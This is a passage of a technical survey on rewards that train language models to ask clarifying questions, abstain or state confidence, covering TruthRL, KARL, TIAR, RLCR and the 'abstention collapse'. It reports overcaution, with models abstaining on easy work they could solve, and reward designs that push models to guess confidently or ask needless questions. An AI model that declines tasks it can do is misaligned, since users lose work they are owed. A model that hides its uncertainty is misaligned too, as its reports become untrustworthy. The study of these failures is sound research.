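*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests longer exchanges. A simulated shopper refers to an item, such as a jacket, and the assistant can ask up to three questions about features like brand, price or position before naming an item. The right item scores 1, a wrong one scores -1, and each question subtracts 0.1. If two jackets are equally likely, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that tells them apart leads to a score of 0.9. Guessing would be better only if a question subtracted more than 1, so the model should ask until one jacket is left.

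Supervised fine-tuning taught a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate an ideal questioner, and it stopped after the right number of questions in 98% of test cases. But such a model would behave the same way if the penalty for asking changed, because its training loss treats a needless question and a wrong answer alike. Further training with GRPO takes the penalty into account, but it made the model slightly worse on average. By the end of one of the five runs, the model answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed more. GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same credit, so it doesn't distinguish the questions that were worth the 0.1 penalty from those that weren't.

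Khebour and Krishnaswamy did better by training a small separate scorer to choose between a question and an answer, both written by the fine-tuned model. The scorer's average reward was 0.940, against 0.938 for imitation alone. Over 99% of its decisions matched a rule that a programmer could write in one line, "ask while more than one item is left". The difficulty for a real agent is finding the possible items, which this test listed for it.

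*Clarification as Supervision* (2025) trains one model to describe an image so that another can answer a question about it without needing clarification. A correct answer earns 1 without clarification and 0.7 with it, which encourages the first model to give a fuller description at the start. An agent can't make the user's request fuller. Under the same reward, it would do better to guess whenever a guess had more than a 70% chance of being right.

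### Budgets

A budget lets a developer set how many questions are acceptable without working out what each one is worth. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues trained simulated household robots with question budgets in a task called Ask-to-Act (*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, 2025). A user says, "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", and the robot must search the home, where it may find several cups. It can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size, such as "Is it the red cup?"

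Ramrakhya and colleagues trained separate models to ask at most K, K+1, K+2 or K+4 questions, where K is the smallest number that would identify the right cup. Models with higher limits succeeded more often, but they also asked more questions for each one needed.

The robot could exceed its question budget, but it lost points for doing so. It earned 10 points for finishing the task and up to 1 point in total for useful questions, and lost 0.05 for each question over budget and 0.01 for every step. An extra question therefore lowered its score by 0.06, and was worth asking if it raised the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. With a budget of K, the robot succeeded in 89.8% of tasks in unfamiliar homes but asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary. A larger penalty might have kept it closer to the budget but lowered its success rate. The method also requires a known K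 for every training task, which is possible in a simulated home where the program stores which cup the user wants.

Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, let the price adjust itself until the model meets its budget. After each batch of training tasks, they update it:

new price = old price + 0.1 × (average questions per task − budget)

If the budget is 0.5 questions and the model averages 0.9, the penalty for asking rises by 0.04. Once the average drops below 0.5, the penalty falls, though never below zero. Each separate request within a message counts toward the budget, so the model can't get around it by bundling requests.

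They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on the edited programming problems in HumanEvalComm, with two runs for each of the budgets below.

| Budget | Questions per problem | Unit tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8% and 76.1% |
| 1.0 | about 0.86 | 76.4% and 77.8% |

With a budget of 0.75 questions per problem, the trained model passed more tests than the untrained one while asking fewer questions. Budgets of 0 and 0.25 made it worse than the untrained model, and budgets above 1 brought no further gain. But better questioning explains only part of the improvement. On problems where both models asked exactly one question, the trained model still scored about seven points higher, probably in part because it wrote better code. Every HumanEvalComm problem also has a gap, so a budget below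 one forces the model to guess on some problems instead of removing needless questions.

### Learning what counts as enough

Penalizing questions or limiting their number doesn't show a model which reply settled the matter. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) teaches this with pairs of example conversations that differ in a single question and answer. The researchers started with simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each reply, a separate model tried several times to diagnose the patient. When a reply raised that model's success rate by at least 50 percentage points, the researchers labelled the conversation up to that point "stop". They then replaced the last question and answer with another pair that left the success rate below 30%, and labelled this version "continue".

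For example, the patient's decisive reply might be that their chest pain comes with sudden bouts of intense fear, which suggests panic attacks. In the other version, the doctor might ask about allergies. The conversations are equally long, so the model has to pay attention to what the patient said. GPT-4o also wrote a reason for each decision, and a 3-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the reasons and the labels.

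This model stopped at better moments than one fine-tuned on ordinary examples, which had mostly learned to stop once a conversation was long. The advantage was smaller on skin conditions, a subject outside its training. In Liu and colleagues' tests on new pairs, the version trained without written reasons decided correctly 84.9% of the time and the version trained with them 66.3%, although the reasons made its decisions steadier over a whole conversation. Adding reinforcement learning tended to make conversations longer again.

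The reinforcement-learning reward treats stopping as correct once one particular diagnostic model, Llama 3.1 8B, is right half the time, which is a low threshold for medicine. A developer would have to choose a higher threshold where mistakes are serious, which again means deciding how many questions a more reliable answer is worth.

Chen and colleagues combine this idea with a charge for long exchanges. Their model first learns from reasoning in which GPT-4o mini has inserted clarifying questions at the steps where the original model was least certain. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

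reward = 1 + helpfulness × (5 − n) ÷ 4 if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

The scale is simplified so that a correct answer earns 1 before any bonus. Here n is the number of clarifying turns, up to five, and a language model rates their helpfulness from 0 to 1. The bonus applies only if the model asked a question. With a helpfulness of 0.8, a correct answer earns 1.8 after one question, 1.6 after two and 1.4 after three. A wrong answer earns nothing, even if the questions were good.

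But a correct answer with no question earns only 1, and by the formula, asking one question with any helpfulness earns more. The reward therefore encourages a first needless question, though it discourages a second and third. Chen and colleagues nonetheless write that it favours answering clear requests directly. Their results fit the formula. On Abg-CoQA, the questions about short stories, the trained model asked for clarification on 49.5% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. It answered only 70.5% of the clear ones directly, compared with 95.6% for GPT-4o.

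### Who sets the price?

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question or the budget. Berant and colleagues leave it to future work to infer the penalty from a user's preferences or feedback, so for now the developer or the user has to set it.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) estimated what a reasonable penalty for each question might be. They ran eight existing models, without training them, on simulated customer-service tasks and capped the number of optional questions. They counted each question as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable.

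| Cap on questions | Attention saved | Task reward lost, out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The questions that models asked beyond a cap of three added about 1.8 points per unit of attention. A cap is therefore better only for users who would give up more than about two points to save one unit.

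The right cap on questions also depends on how well the model asks them. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. For users who value a unit of attention at three points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

A fixed penalty per question also doesn't account for much of what annoys people. When two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time, mainly because its questions were less worth asking. The length of the questions hardly mattered. A fairer penalty would be larger for requesting an order number the agent could look up than for asking which replacement the customer wants.

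A single penalty for asking questions serves users badly if they differ in how much they mind being asked. Suppose a question raises accuracy by 10 points, and half the users would set the penalty at 2 points and the other half at 20. A model trained on the average penalty of 11 never asks, so each patient user loses a net 8 points. A model trained on a penalty of 2 always asks, so each impatient user loses a net 10. A model that takes the penalty as an input can ask the patient users and guess for the others. Pu and colleagues' written notes about a busy executive and a waiting supervisor had a similar effect, though they don't specify how much accuracy the user would give up to avoid a question.

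The same user may also want different behaviour for different tasks. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent weigh the stakes of the decision and the user's effort each time, without any training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) likewise compares the value of asking, minus a penalty for the question, with the value of acting at once. Suppose an agent is 90% sure which folder of old reports to delete, and the right choice earns 1 point. If a wrong choice loses 1 point, asking is worthwhile when the penalty is below 0.2 points. If the wrong folder is irreplaceable and deleting it loses 20 points, the limit rises to 2.1 points, so the agent should still ask a user who has said not to disturb them over small things.

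## How does a reward teach a model to say it does not know?

An agent can't always get missing information by asking for it. The user may not know the answer, or may be asleep, and then the agent has to guess or abstain. A completion reward favours guessing. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model that is 20% sure of an answer earns 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing would still earn more if the model were only 1% sure.

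*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining never has the best expected score under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. A request for clarification earns nothing under such grading, just as abstaining does. Only one of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

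Scoring by accuracy alone can rank a model higher even when it makes far more errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and did not answer the rest. o4-mini was therefore more accurate, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the instructions told both models to guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score in the first test came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

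### Charging for wrong answers

Some school exams discourage guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers. A ternary reward does the same in training. It gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average:

expected reward = p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when *p* is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ).

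| Penalty λ | Answer only if more than | Guess when 20% sure | Guess when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% sure | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −7.0 | −1.0 |

A developer can also score wrong answers 0 and give partial credit for abstaining. A credit of 0.75 sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3 for wrong answers. In GRPO, both versions produce identical advantages, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the difference in scale.

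Telling a model the penalty is not enough to make it follow this rule. Kalai and colleagues stated the rule in prompts to four frontier models from 2025. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models on maths, medical and science questions with penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time.

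### Deciding in advance what the model knows

An earlier method, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), used supervised fine-tuning. The researchers had a model answer every training question once, added "I am sure" to the examples it got right and "I am unsure" to the others, and fine-tuned the model on both. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained this way scored 68.9 for ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. A 3-billion-parameter model hardly benefited.

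The labels describe the model as it was before training, and one lucky guess counts as knowledge. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test by sampling 256 answers to each question and making "I don't know" the target only if all 256 were wrong. The trained model abstained far too widely. After training on factual questions, it abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K's school maths problems, although it had solved 83.0% of them before training.

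### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues' own method, TruthRL, uses GRPO with a penalty of 1. Under a right-or-wrong reward, an abstention and a wrong answer always get the same advantage. The ternary reward separates them, as these groups of four rollouts show:

| Rollouts in the group | Right-or-wrong reward: abstention | Ternary reward: abstention | Ternary reward: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
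| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 right, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | −1.00 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 3 right, 1 abstention | −1.73 | −1.73 | – |

With a penalty of λ, abstaining does worse than the group's average when right answers make up more than λ ÷ (1 + λ) of the attempted answers, the threshold from the formula. With a penalty of 1, this means right answers must outnumber wrong ones. The second row is therefore a counterexample to Wei and colleagues' claim that every group containing both an abstention and a right answer discourages abstaining. The group serves as a rough measure of how likely the model is to be right, and nobody has to label the questions in advance. The measure also updates as the model learns. When Wei and colleagues added a bonus for abstaining on questions that the untrained model had failed 256 times, the results got slightly worse, which they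 attribute to the list of questions being out of date.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. Truthfulness is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which they call hallucinations. The table gives Llama's averages over the four sets.

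| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | −26.7 |
| No | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 10.5 |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Yes | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

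On CRAG with documents provided, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and increased right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%, raising the truthfulness score from 5.3 to 37.2. The abstention it taught also transferred to GSM8K better than abstention learned through supervised training. The TruthRL model abstained on only 2.7% of GSM8K problems and solved 84.6%.

TruthRL's reward measures truthfulness, so TruthRL was likely to score well on that metric. The right-or-wrong reward produced more right answers, and someone who can easily spot and discard errors might prefer the model trained with it. With documents, TruthRL produced 7.8 points fewer right answers than the right-or-wrong reward, but also 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the benefit of a right one.

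### Training at several penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models at different penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their main test was Knights and Knaves, a kind of logic puzzle in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained without a penalty got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell to 3% or less, and the models abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. (At a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.)

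The results on real maths problems were less tidy. On the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced errors to 6.25% and lowered right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. Compared with training without a penalty, it lost about three right answers for every error it avoided. That is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but few users of a maths assistant would weigh errors that heavily.

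### Handing the question to another model

When a model abstains, the problem can also be passed to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem to the most cautious model first and, if it abstained, to the next most cautious, ending with the one trained without a penalty. On the logic puzzles, this chain solved 88.1% using 2.2 attempts on average, while the model trained without a penalty solved 84% on its own. On MATH, the full chain got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong. Stopping before the last model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. The model trained with a penalty of 1 did about as well on its own, with 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, and it needs only one attempt.

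Asking the same model again worked better on the puzzles. The model with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% at the first attempt and abstained on 19.5%. When it could retry up to 64 times after abstaining, it solved 92.5%, but its errors rose from about 3% to 7%. About four in five of the answers that replaced abstentions were right, which suggests that the model had been giving up on many puzzles it could solve.

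None of this helps with an underspecified task, where a bolder model will simply guess.

### Quitting partway through

A model can't always judge a problem's difficulty before trying it, because a promising line of reasoning may go wrong halfway. Wrong attempts also tend to be longer than right ones, so stopping them early saves computation. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read a language model's internal activity after each token and estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. Generation stops when the estimate falls below the credit for abstaining, which applies the ternary threshold at every token instead of once. They prove that, with accurate estimates, this method does at least as well as deciding only at the start.

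The tests used two models on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Phi-3-mini normally solves 16% of OlympiadBench. When the method made it abstain on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the remaining ones right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided before any reasoning. But those right answers covered only about 6% of all the problems, so the model had given up more than half of the right answers it normally gets. The method trains only the small network, so the language model itself learns nothing. A developer can change the threshold without retraining anything.

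Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a model to decide when to abstain by giving it partial credit for abstaining. They also had to change the training objective, because the reward alone could lead to a model that always abstained. The decision often appeared in the trained model's written reasoning. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model stuck on a geometry problem wrote, "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1." One trained to abstain wrote that it was "not confident in solving this problem at this moment" and answered "I don't know". On AIME, a difficult school maths competition, the model trained with the most cautious setting got 8.9% of the problems wrong, compared with 79.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and its share of right answers was only 3.1 percentage points lower. It must have abstained on more than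 70% of the problems, nearly all of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

### When a question would have been better

Abstaining ends the attempt, but an agent that asks a question may still complete the task. In the example of the two folders of old reports, suppose deleting the right folder earns 1, deleting the wrong one carries a penalty of 3, and asking carries a penalty of 0.1. A guess between two equally likely folders then earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, abstaining earns 0, and asking before deleting the right folder earns 0.9. Asking first and abstaining if the user doesn't reply is better on average than abstaining at once, as long as the chance of a reply is above 10%.

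TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation train models without a user to ask, so a model can't discover that asking a question and then finishing the task earns 0.9. If a developer used the same reward on underspecified tasks, the model would learn to stop when a short question would have let it finish. The reward suits tasks where the user can't supply the missing information, such as what the auditors will want in five years, because asking lowers the reward by 0.1 and tells the agent nothing new.

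*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain on unanswerable questions and explain what is missing, using a reward that checks the explanation. For example, a model asked about a dog's medicine might reply, "I can't work out the dose without the dog's weight." This is an abstention, but the owner can supply the weight and try again. The trained model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

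### The cost of abstaining too often

An agent that abstains on a task it could have done leaves the work to the user, who may never find out that the agent could have done it. Raising the threshold makes this more common. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The results are for Llama on CRAG, with documents.

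| Reward for abstaining | Answer only if more than | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% sure | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% sure | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% sure | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% increased the abstention rate by 8.6 percentage points, and nearly all the new abstentions replaced wrong answers. Raising it from 50% to 75% added another 9.7 points, of which 6.1 replaced right answers. This is expected, because a model that answers only when it is at least 75% sure has to withhold some answers that are more likely right than wrong.

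How many right answers a model should give up to avoid wrong ones depends on who deals with the errors. A programmer whose tests catch a bad patch within seconds loses little from a wrong guess, but might lose an hour to a needless "I can't do this". A model should be much more confident before it deletes an irreplaceable archive. It would therefore help if one model could adjust to the stakes. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on MATH with the penalty stated in each prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points for models trained separately. Arora and colleagues instead used instructions ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing", and got their AIME result from a single model trained on five such levels of caution.

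## Why does training for abstention sometimes collapse?

Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle model learned to abstain on every puzzle when the penalty for a wrong answer was 20. By the formula, it should still have answered any puzzle it was more than 95% sure of. A model can also fail in the opposite way and never abstain, however large the penalty. The formula gives the best behaviour under a reward, but training finds that behaviour only by comparing rollouts the model happens to produce.

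### Groups with nothing to compare

Suppose a question is too hard for the model, so its four rollouts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Under the ternary reward, GRPO gives these advantages:

| Abstentions among the four | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

When some rollouts in a group abstain and others don't, training makes abstaining more likely. Eventually all four rollouts abstain, and learning stops because there is no difference between them to learn from. A model that never abstains is also stuck, because it produces no abstentions for training to reinforce. The same is true of a model that never asks clarifying questions.

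When a group has only two kinds of outcome, the normalized rewards are the same for a penalty of 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference. The size of the penalty therefore matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Leaving out the division doesn't solve the problem when the model never abstains. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, deducted a fixed amount from the reward for every answer, right or wrong. If every rollout in a group answers, they all get the same deduction, and subtracting the mean removes it.

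Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the slide towards constant abstention the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. They sorted rollouts from a 7B and an 8B model and found that, among the groups that teach a model whether to abstain, those with only wrong answers and abstentions dominated. With a batch size of 64, the ternary reward quickly led to 100% abstention. With larger batches, accuracy also fell early on, but less severely.

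### The collapse law

These groups explain why a model abstains on hard questions, but not why it stops answering easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that a model can stop answering easy questions under three conditions. First, answering everything must lose points on average. Second, abstaining must be an action the model chooses during training. Third, the decisions on different questions must depend on shared parameters applied to a bounded signal, such as a confidence between 0 and 1. If each question had its own parameters, the model would settle close to the right decision on each one.

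Their experiments show how sharing one tendency to answer across hard and easy questions does harm. In the training mix, 80% of the questions are hard and 20% are easy. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5. If the model is right on 25% of the hard questions, answering them earns 0.25 − 0.75 × 4.5 ≈ −3.1 points on average. If it is right on 95% of the easy ones, answering them earns about +0.7. The average over the mix is −2.4, so training lowers the shared tendency to answer, and the model stops answering the easy questions too.

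Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, called a KL penalty after the measure of distance it uses (Kullback–Leibler divergence). It might seem to prevent such a collapse. In the paper's model, the chance of answering is s = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is an adjustable number, and training pushes v by

s(1 − s) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here m is the expected reward for answering, v₀ is the original value of v, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both the reward and the pull back towards the original model. It falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so both effects become weak when the model rarely answers.

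The KL penalty also does little to discourage a model from abstaining on every question. If the original model answers 88% of questions, a model that always abstains has a divergence of ln(1 ÷ 0.12) ≈ 2.1. At a typical strength of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.02 points per question, far less than the loss that abstaining avoids. The penalty would be infinite if the divergence were measured in the opposite direction, but standard training doesn't do that.

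The "law" is that, under further conditions a developer can check from the training logs, the average reward rises towards zero roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. A developer watching the reward would therefore see steady improvement while the model answered less and less. The model can eventually recover, but this may take a very long time.

When answers are so rare that a group of four contains at most one, GRPO's normalization gives a right answer an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −1.73, regardless of the size of the penalty for errors. GRPO then pushes the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even if the developer chose a penalty that requires 90%. DAPO discards groups with equal rewards and samples new ones, but this doesn't fix the collapse because the expected reward signal per rollout stays the same.

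The proof covers a simplified decision mechanism, and its extension to whole models excludes ordinary transformers, where answers and refusals share parameters, so those have to be tested by experiment. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B three times, restricting its first token to a choice between answering and refusing. On 500 easy questions, the median chance of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%.

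A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10. The model stayed silent for about 6,000 steps, then recovered on most of the easy questions. These runs show that the collapse can happen in a full model. However, the researchers built the training mix to cause it, and they did not test refusals in free text.

They offer two reasons why TruthRL reduced errors without collapsing. It used a penalty of 1, which GRPO's distortion leaves unchanged, and its training data may not have met the first condition. The second reason is doubtful where the model had no documents. Answering every question would then have lost points on Wei and colleagues' test sets, yet the TruthRL model still answered about half of the questions. Test results are only a rough guide to the training data, but a model that would lose points on average by answering evidently doesn't always learn to abstain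 on every question.

### Varying the reward for abstaining

The experiment in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, January 2026) fits the first condition well. The researchers trained two models with GRPO on multiple-choice medical exam questions, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. Right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1. If abstaining earns r, answering is better only when the model's confidence in its answer exceeds (1 + r) ÷ 2.

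| Reward for abstaining | Answer only if more than | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen3 4B: right | Qwen3 4B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% sure | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% sure | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% sure | 15.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 16.0% |
| +0.3 | 65% sure | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41.0% |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% right when it had to answer, which is below the last two thresholds, and those are the two settings where it mostly or entirely stopped answering. Qwen3 got 67.5% right, just above all four thresholds, and never collapsed. Jha and colleagues attribute Qwen3's resilience to its size, but its higher accuracy explains the pattern equally well. (The test set had only about 100 questions.)

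Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found instead that the size of the abstention reward had little effect. They retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, using three models and three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, the model answered more questions when abstaining earned more. The type of question may explain the difference from Jha and colleagues' results. The size of the abstention reward matters only in groups with all three outcomes. Such groups are probably more common with four-option questions, where guesses are often right, than with obscure factual questions.

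The opposite happened in Jha and colleagues' experiments on open-ended maths problems. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" on 0.03% of problems, so only about one in 400 groups of eight rollouts would contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning, it never abstained, and it got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong.

They then added supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of the examples. After reinforcement learning, this model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Its share of right answers was 31 points lower than with reinforcement learning alone, and its share of wrong answers was 8 points lower, although the two runs used different abstention rewards. Choosing the "I don't know" examples by what the model got wrong, as R-Tuning does, worked even worse. About 60% of that model's replies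 were "I don't know" after fine-tuning, and it didn't recover.

### KARL

Gao and colleagues try to avoid both failures by letting each group decide the reward:

| Rollouts in the group | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer | – | +1 | −1 |

This reward alone doesn't avoid the trap, because a group with only wrong answers and abstentions still favours abstaining. KARL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, half the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so groups with only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect for those questions. In the second, every question uses the new reward.

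The mix of questions in the first stage was critical. Without any right-or-wrong questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%, close to its results with the ternary reward. With only right-or-wrong questions, it stopped abstaining in the first stage and never abstained again, even though the second stage rewarded abstention.

These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, after training on 19,200 similar ones:

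| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 44.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 24.2% |

KARL produces more right answers than the ternary reward, but also more wrong ones. For Llama, right answers rise by 7.8 points and wrong ones by 5.2. For Qwen, right answers rise by 14.4 points and wrong ones by 19.1. KARL is better for both models on the researchers' own reliability score. But if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the ternary reward is better for Qwen.

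KARL also sets a low bar for knowing an answer, since one correct answer in eight rollouts is enough. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of meeting that bar, and when it does, abstaining earns the same −1 as a wrong answer. The method therefore encourages guesses that the ternary reward would discourage, which makes it unsuitable where errors have serious consequences.

### TIAR

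Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that the ternary reward treats every question as equally difficult. Their method keeps that reward but changes the advantage of each abstention:

new advantage = GRPO advantage + (1 − 2p̂)

Here p̂ is the share of the group's attempted answers that are right. With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is 1/6 and an abstention's advantage rises from +0.71 to +1.37. With five right answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the abstention's advantage falls from −0.71 to −1.37. The researchers first tried putting 1 − 2p̂ into the reward itself, but that changed the group's mean reward and weakened the signal for right answers on hard questions.

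TIAR's added term leaves the threshold at 50%, although the paper presents it as a replacement for that fixed threshold. GRPO already favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and the added term changes sign at the same point, so it only strengthens the existing push. In groups with no right answers, this is the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. The model still learns nothing from a group in which every rollout abstains.

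On AbstentionBench, the Llama model trained with TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstaining than the ternary version on 17 of 31 subsets, about what chance would give. Average accuracy was 72.6% with TIAR and 72.7% with the ternary version. Each result comes from one run of 20 training steps, which is too short to show whether TIAR prevents a later collapse.

### Training a confidence instead of an abstention

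The model can also answer every question in training and state how confident it is. Once the model is in use, the developer hides answers whose stated confidence is below a chosen threshold. Because every rollout contains an answer to grade, the model can't collapse into abstaining on every question during training.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train this with a method called RLCR:

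reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average if it states 70% confidence, and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if it claims certainty. In general, a model with probability p of being right scores highest by stating p as its confidence, which gives an average score of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first c, it could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence.

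The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they first removed one or both of those paragraphs. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: right | Six other sets: calibration error |
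|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR fixed the overconfidence on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so a developer who hides answers with stated confidence below 75% can't rely on at least 75% of the rest being right.

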